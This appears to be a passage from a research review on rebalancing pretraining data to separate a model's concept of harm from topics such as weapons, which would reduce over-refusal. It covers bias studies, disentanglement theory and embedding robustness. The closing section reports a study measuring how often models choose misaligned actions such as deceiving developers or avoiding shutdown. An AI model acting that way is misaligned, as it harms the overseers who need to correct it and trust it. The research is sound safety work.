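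They then trained RoBERTa on the rewritten text. Like other BERT-type models, RoBERTa learns to fill in missing words using the text on both sides. The table compares the resulting models with ordinary ones on three tests of social bias. HolisticBias measures the percentage of pairs of descriptive terms that a model treats significantly differently in the same sentences. WEAT and SEAT measure the percentage of tests that find a significant association. Lower is better on all three. CrowS-Pairs measures how often the model gives a stereotyped sentence a higher probability than its counterpart, so the ideal score is 50%.

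| Test | 16 GB, ordinary | 16 GB, swapped | 160 GB, ordinary | 160 GB, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HolisticBias, gender | 36.1 | 19.9 | 40.6 | 35.7 |
| HolisticBias, age | 42.9 | 38.9 | 36.4 | 41.7 |
| HolisticBias, race | 27.3 | 23.8 | 28.4 | 27.6 |
| WEAT and SEAT | 53.5 | 40.0 | 60.0 | 36.7 |
| CrowS-Pairs, gender | 52.3 | 51.9 | 55.0 | 51.5 |
| CrowS-Pairs, age | 50.6 | 63.2 | 66.7 | 63.2 |
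| CrowS-Pairs, race | 55.0 | 55.0 | 53.9 | 57.6 |

Gender bias on HolisticBias fell by 45% with the smaller corpus but only 12% with the larger one. WEAT and SEAT scores, however, improved more with the larger corpus. Some scores for race and age got worse. Other researchers had already trained the ordinary model for the larger corpus, so that comparison is less controlled. Average scores on language tasks hardly changed, going from 83.26 to 83.32 with the smaller corpus and from 84.29 to 84.65 with the larger.

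In the same study, Qian and colleagues measured how much balanced pretraining helps when the fine-tuning data is also balanced. They fine-tuned the models on five tasks, swapped demographic words in the test examples, and counted how often the models changed their answers. The table gives the average percentage of changed answers, where lower is better.

| Where the researchers swapped words | 16 GB | 160 GB |
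|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 4.75 | 4.66 |
| Pretraining text only | 4.25 | 3.57 |
| Fine-tuning data only | 4.08 | 3.23 |
| Both | 3.39 | 3.19 |

Swapping words in the fine-tuning data helped more than swapping them in the pretraining text, and took a small fraction of the resources. With the larger corpus, swapping words in both was barely better than changing only the fine-tuning data. If refusal behaves the same way, adding matched harmless examples to safety training would achieve most of what rebalancing the pretraining data could. But these tasks are not about safety, and they test whether a model's answers depend on identity words, not how it represents those words.

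Swapping also makes some text false. One rewritten passage describes an English King Victor whose life matches Queen Victoria's. Qian and colleagues accept this for research but warn that the method may not suit tasks that depend on facts. A developer who randomly rewrote the harmful or harmless details of chemistry and medicine would risk much worse errors.

### Small models with control runs

In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) repeated this kind of experiment with controls that Qian and colleagues had not used. They pretrained small BERT-type models on about 100 million words, including subtitles, Wikipedia and transcripts of speech to children. One run took about 30 GPU-hours, compared with more than 500 for the original BERT. They measured bias as the average of CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, a similar test, and measured ability with three tests of grammar and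 basic world knowledge.

One training run used a corpus with an added gender-swapped copy of every sentence that contained a gendered word, which made the corpus 59% larger. A control run instead added duplicates of an equal number of random sentences. All models trained for the same number of steps, regardless of corpus size. With ordinary text, bias appeared early. The swapped copies kept bias from growing as it did with ordinary text. Ability grew more slowly at first but ended close to normal. The duplicated sentences slowed learning about as much but reduced bias only slightly, so most of the benefit came from the new combinations, not from repetition. Four runs with different random seeds gave similar results.

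Trhlik and colleagues also used Qian and colleagues' rewriting model to swap references to gender and race at random. It changed 84.9% of the 128-token chunks, almost always by changing gender. This reduced bias more than the gender-swapped copies did and slightly improved ability. They suggest that the rewriting added more varied wording and covered more groups. It may also have tidied the word order of badly written sentences, which could explain the gain in ability.

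Another pair of runs changed the 3.39% of sentences that classifiers had labelled toxic or hateful. Deleting them reduced social bias considerably and ability slightly. Deleting the same number of other sentences reduced ability by a similar amount but bias by less, so the toxic sentences themselves contributed to the bias. Having a language model rewrite the toxic sentences politely, with the same meaning, reduced bias surprisingly little. Trhlik and colleagues suspect that the rewriting model introduced its own biases. The polite versions may also have kept the original stereotypes.

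The paper plots the results of these pretraining runs as curves and gives no table of effect sizes, so they are hard to compare with those from the larger corpora. Its tests measure the probability a model assigns to sentences, not harmfulness, refusal or the angle between two directions. BERT-type models also don't write answers to requests, so they can't show over-refusal in the usual sense. The control runs are still valuable because they separate the effect of rebalancing from the effect of changing the amount of text.

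### Balancing a billion captioned images

In *CLIP the Bias*, Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024) rebalanced data on a much larger scale. They trained more than 150 models to match images with captions, each on a billion image–caption pairs. Their algorithm chose which pairs to keep so that men and women appeared equally often and gender was uncorrelated with occupation. It dropped about 10% of the data, so the models saw some examples twice.

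In another version, they also removed the correlation between gender and associated things such as computers and briefcases, because a model could still link pilots with men after the balancing. Cockpits look like machines, and machines appear with men elsewhere in the data. Similarly, weapons and harm could stay connected through slang or angry wording.

Both versions reduced the tendency to link occupations with a gender, but the version that balanced more things reduced it less. The researchers think the algorithm could not meet all the requirements at once, so the extra ones made it harder to meet the original. Balancing more things did help reduce the models' tendency to favour "man" over "woman" for images that contained no evidence of either.

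A developer who wants to separate harm from many topics, tones and formats would face the same competition. Ten yes-or-no properties have 1,024 combinations, and most would be rare even in a very large corpus. Choosing a few important properties and adding text for those is more realistic than making all the properties independent.

The models' preference for "man" over "woman" depended mostly on the data they saw last, even if it made up only 10% of training. The link between gender and occupation depended instead on how much of the training used balanced data, whether that data came first or last. The link between harm and weapons is the same kind of association, so a short rebalanced stage at the end of pretraining might not be enough to weaken it. Balancing also improved image classification but made the models worse at matching images with captions, though better data and a newer design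 seemed to offset this loss.

### When independent latents must mix correlated factors

The theory of disentanglement concerns when a model will represent each underlying factor separately. One type of model generates an image from several hidden numbers, called latents, which it draws independently of one another. It is disentangled if each latent controls one factor, such as a person's height or foot length. *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager and colleagues, 2021) proved that correlated data can make disentanglement impossible for this type of model.

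The main step of the argument is short. Suppose that height depends only on the latent *z*₁ and foot length only on *z*₂. Since the latents are independent, so are the factors:

P(height, foot length) = P(height) × P(foot length)

Tall people tend to have longer feet, so a model with one latent for height and an independent one for foot size generates too many tall people with small feet and does not fit the data. To fit perfectly, independent latents have to mix the two factors. For instance, one latent could control overall size and another how large the feet are for that size. The proof assumes that a smooth, reversible function can turn the distribution of the real factors into that of the latents.

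The team tested this on 4,260 models trained on computer-generated shapes and images of a robot arm. They scored how hard it was to separate two factors in each model's latents. The score was 0.38 when an object's size and the viewing angle were strongly correlated, 0.13 when they were weakly correlated, and 0.08 when they were independent, so reducing a correlation helped even without removing it. Correlation had a smaller effect in the other two datasets, where it raised the score from 0.11 to 0.17 and from 0.16 to 0.20.

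The models still encoded the distinction, though. One could accurately reconstruct images with combinations of size and angle that never occurred in its training data. A correction learned from 100 labeled images lowered the score from 0.38 to 0.17, and one learned from 10,000 lowered it to 0.15. Training on pairs of images that differed in a single factor worked even better and often separated the factors perfectly, although the pairs preserved the correlation. So a small amount of well-chosen information can sometimes replace a balanced dataset.

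Several assumptions of the proof fail for language models. A language model does not sample independent latent variables, so nothing in its design requires the directions for harm and topic to vary independently. It can represent the two separately and learn in its later layers how often they occur together. Harm and topic may also be closer to yes-or-no properties than to continuous quantities, and no language model fits its training text perfectly. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a language model must entangle harm with weapons. The toy networks that merged correlated features are a closer comparison, and they did so because they had too few dimensions to represent each feature separately.

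Balancing the data wouldn't guarantee separation either. Träuble and colleagues cite an earlier theorem that, even when the factors are independent, a model of this type can fit the data perfectly with latent variables that mix them. Something else, such as labels or a suitable design, has to steer the model towards separating the factors.

### Which combinations need to exist

Rebalancing may not need to make the concepts fully independent. *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support* (2022) requires only that every combination of the factors' values be possible in the model's representation, even if some combinations are rare. Adding this requirement to existing methods improved disentanglement by more than 60% on common benchmarks when correlations changed. By this reasoning, a developer should make sure the pretraining data contains polite fraud and harmless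 weapons manuals before trying to make them common. However, these gains came from changing the training objective, and ordinary pretraining has no term that rewards a model for keeping rare combinations possible.

In *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts*, Funke, Vicol and colleagues (2021) argue that the goal should be conditional independence. Their simplest example has two factors with a correlation of 0.8 and a noisy measurement of each. The best prediction of a factor on this data is 0.81 times its own measurement plus 0.14 times the other factor's measurement, because the correlation helps correct for noise. Including the other measurement makes the prediction worse on data in which the factors are unrelated. The table shows the percentage of variation in the factors that three approaches explain.

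| Training goal | Factors correlated, as in training | Factors uncorrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate predictions only | 91.9 | 87.6 |
| Accurate predictions and independent codes | 69.8 | 65.0 |
| Accurate predictions and conditionally independent codes | 90.9 | 90.9 |

Because the two factors are not independent, forcing the model's codes for them to be independent makes at least one code lose some information about its own factor. Conditional independence requires less. For harm and weapons, it requires that the harm code not help predict the weapons code among harmful documents, or among harmless ones. The same must hold among documents about weapons and among those that aren't. The two codes can still be correlated across all documents, because harm and weapons do appear together in text.

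Funke and colleagues also trained a classifier for conditional independence on photographs of faces, selected so that most of the men smiled and most of the women did not. It failed to recognise the rare unsmiling men 25% of the time, compared with 49% for an ordinary classifier. Both were trained on the same unbalanced photographs, so changing the training objective achieved some of the improvement that new data might have brought.

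The method needs labels for the factors and a separate part of the representation for each one, and ordinary pretraining has neither. The method could still guide an evaluation, such as checking whether a model gives equally harmful documents about fraud and weapons the same harm score.

A short request about explosives may be ambiguous, like the noisy inputs in the first example. If most such requests in the training text are harmful, the topic is useful evidence that this one is too. A model trained on rebalanced text would give that evidence less weight. It would probably handle exceptions, such as harmless questions about explosives, better but judge ambiguous requests less accurately wherever the original correlation still holds. In the first example, rebalancing lowers accuracy by one percentage point on data with the original correlation and raises it by 3.3 points on uncorrelated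 data.

### When other words carry the same structure

The main objection to rebalancing is that a concept's position may not depend much on the co-occurrences a developer changes. Karkada and colleagues tested this with a co-occurrence table for 25,000 words from Wikipedia. They removed the entries for every pair of months and computed 1,000-dimensional word vectors from the rest. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and the dot products of their vectors were close to the removed values. In a related test, a handful of very seasonal words was enough to recover the order of the months, but number words such as "one" and "seven" were not.

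The proof relies on many words sharing the seasonal pattern. The pattern's strength grows in proportion to the number of seasonal words, but removing the co-occurrences among the twelve months changes only 144 entries in the table. With enough seasonal words, that change is tiny compared with the gap in strength between the seasonal pattern and the next one. By a standard theorem about matrices, the strongest patterns, and therefore the word vectors, then barely change.

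A simplified calculation shows how large the protection can be. Suppose 1,000 words share one pattern and every pair has the same PMI. If a developer sets the PMI to zero for all pairs among twelve of these words, the strongest pattern in the new table still gives those twelve 98.8% of the weight it gives the others. Even if the developer does this for 500 of the words, they still get 62% of the others' weight, because each one still co-occurs with the other 500.

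If the concepts of harm and weapons share many context words, deleting every sentence that contains both "bomb" and "kill" would do little to separate them. Both words would still appear near "detonate", "target", "victim" and hundreds of others, and a model could recover the link from those. Using a word list to choose which documents to rebalance has the same weakness.

The objection is weaker against swapping, because swapping changes more than the co-occurrences within a small group of words. If every sentence with "he" gets a copy with "she", the two words co-occur with every other word at nearly the same rates. That may be why the gender experiments worked. But "dress" and "lipstick" would still appear together, so a gendered pattern could remain among the other words even after "he" and "she" were no longer part of it.

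Adding whole documents can also overcome the objection, at least in principle. A museum catalogue of rifles puts hundreds of weapons words in a harmless context, while a fraud letter puts harmful intent among words about banking. If harmful intent is a hidden variable that affects many words at once, as the season is, enough varied documents like these would change how often it occurs with other hidden variables, and so would change the co-occurrences of all the words that depend on them. Rebalancing therefore has to work on the intent of whole documents, which requires a good classifier for harm.

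The new documents also have to vary in style. If a language model writes all the harmless text about weapons while the harmful text comes from forums, the model in training could tell the two apart by style and learn little about intent. Rephrasing by GPT-4o caused a similar problem in the tests of harmfulness probes. Using several models as writers and including human text in both the harmless and harmful documents would reduce the risk.

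It is uncertain how far the objection applies to language models. Karkada and colleagues proved their results for word embeddings and for continuous properties such as the time of year. They mention earlier evidence that gender analogies in word embeddings survive when researchers delete every sentence containing both words of a pair, so yes-or-no properties may be similarly robust. This robustness depends on having far fewer dimensions than words. With enough dimensions, the vectors reproduce every entry in the co-occurrence table, including those set to zero. Large language models have thousands of dimensions but vocabularies many times larger, and they use context, which the theory leaves out.

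### A related test on AI behaviour

None of these experiments changed how often harm and a topic appear together. *Alignment Pretraining* comes closer by changing the link between AI systems and misbehaviour in the pretraining text. The researchers trained 6.9-billion-parameter models, then asked them to choose between two actions as an AI assistant. One action was always misaligned, such as deceiving the developers or avoiding shutdown. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action before any safety training. The last column covers questions that the researchers had written no synthetic documents for.

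| Pretraining text | Questions covered by the documents | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| About 1% added text on misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| About 1% added text on well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Adding text about the rarer combination, AI systems that behave well when they could gain from behaving badly, worked much better than removing text about AI. The amount of new text can't explain this, since an equal amount about misaligned AI had a small effect in the opposite direction or none. The difference remained after identical safety training. With a system prompt that asked for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model trained with the added good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on unchanged text. Adding the examples lowered the average score on seven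 tests of general ability by at most four percentage points.

These results show that adding a small amount of text to the pretraining data can change a safety-relevant association. They don't show that the model now represents AI and misbehaviour more separately, because the researchers measured the model's choices and not the directions that represent the two concepts. The added documents also explain why the AI rejects the bad action, so the model may have learned what an AI assistant is supposed to choose while the concepts overlap as much as before. A catalogue of rifles contains no similar guidance on how to respond to a request.

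Adding the documents only in the final 10% of pretraining gave most of the benefit. This matters for cost because each full run took about 20,000 hours on an H100, one of Nvidia's data-centre chips. In the captioned-image models, by contrast, associations changed only gradually as the amount of balanced training increased. Those models did change their defaults quickly, though, and learning what an AI assistant does may be more like changing a default than like separating two correlated properties. If so, adding the documents late could cheaply improve a model's conduct but would probably do less to separate harm from topic.
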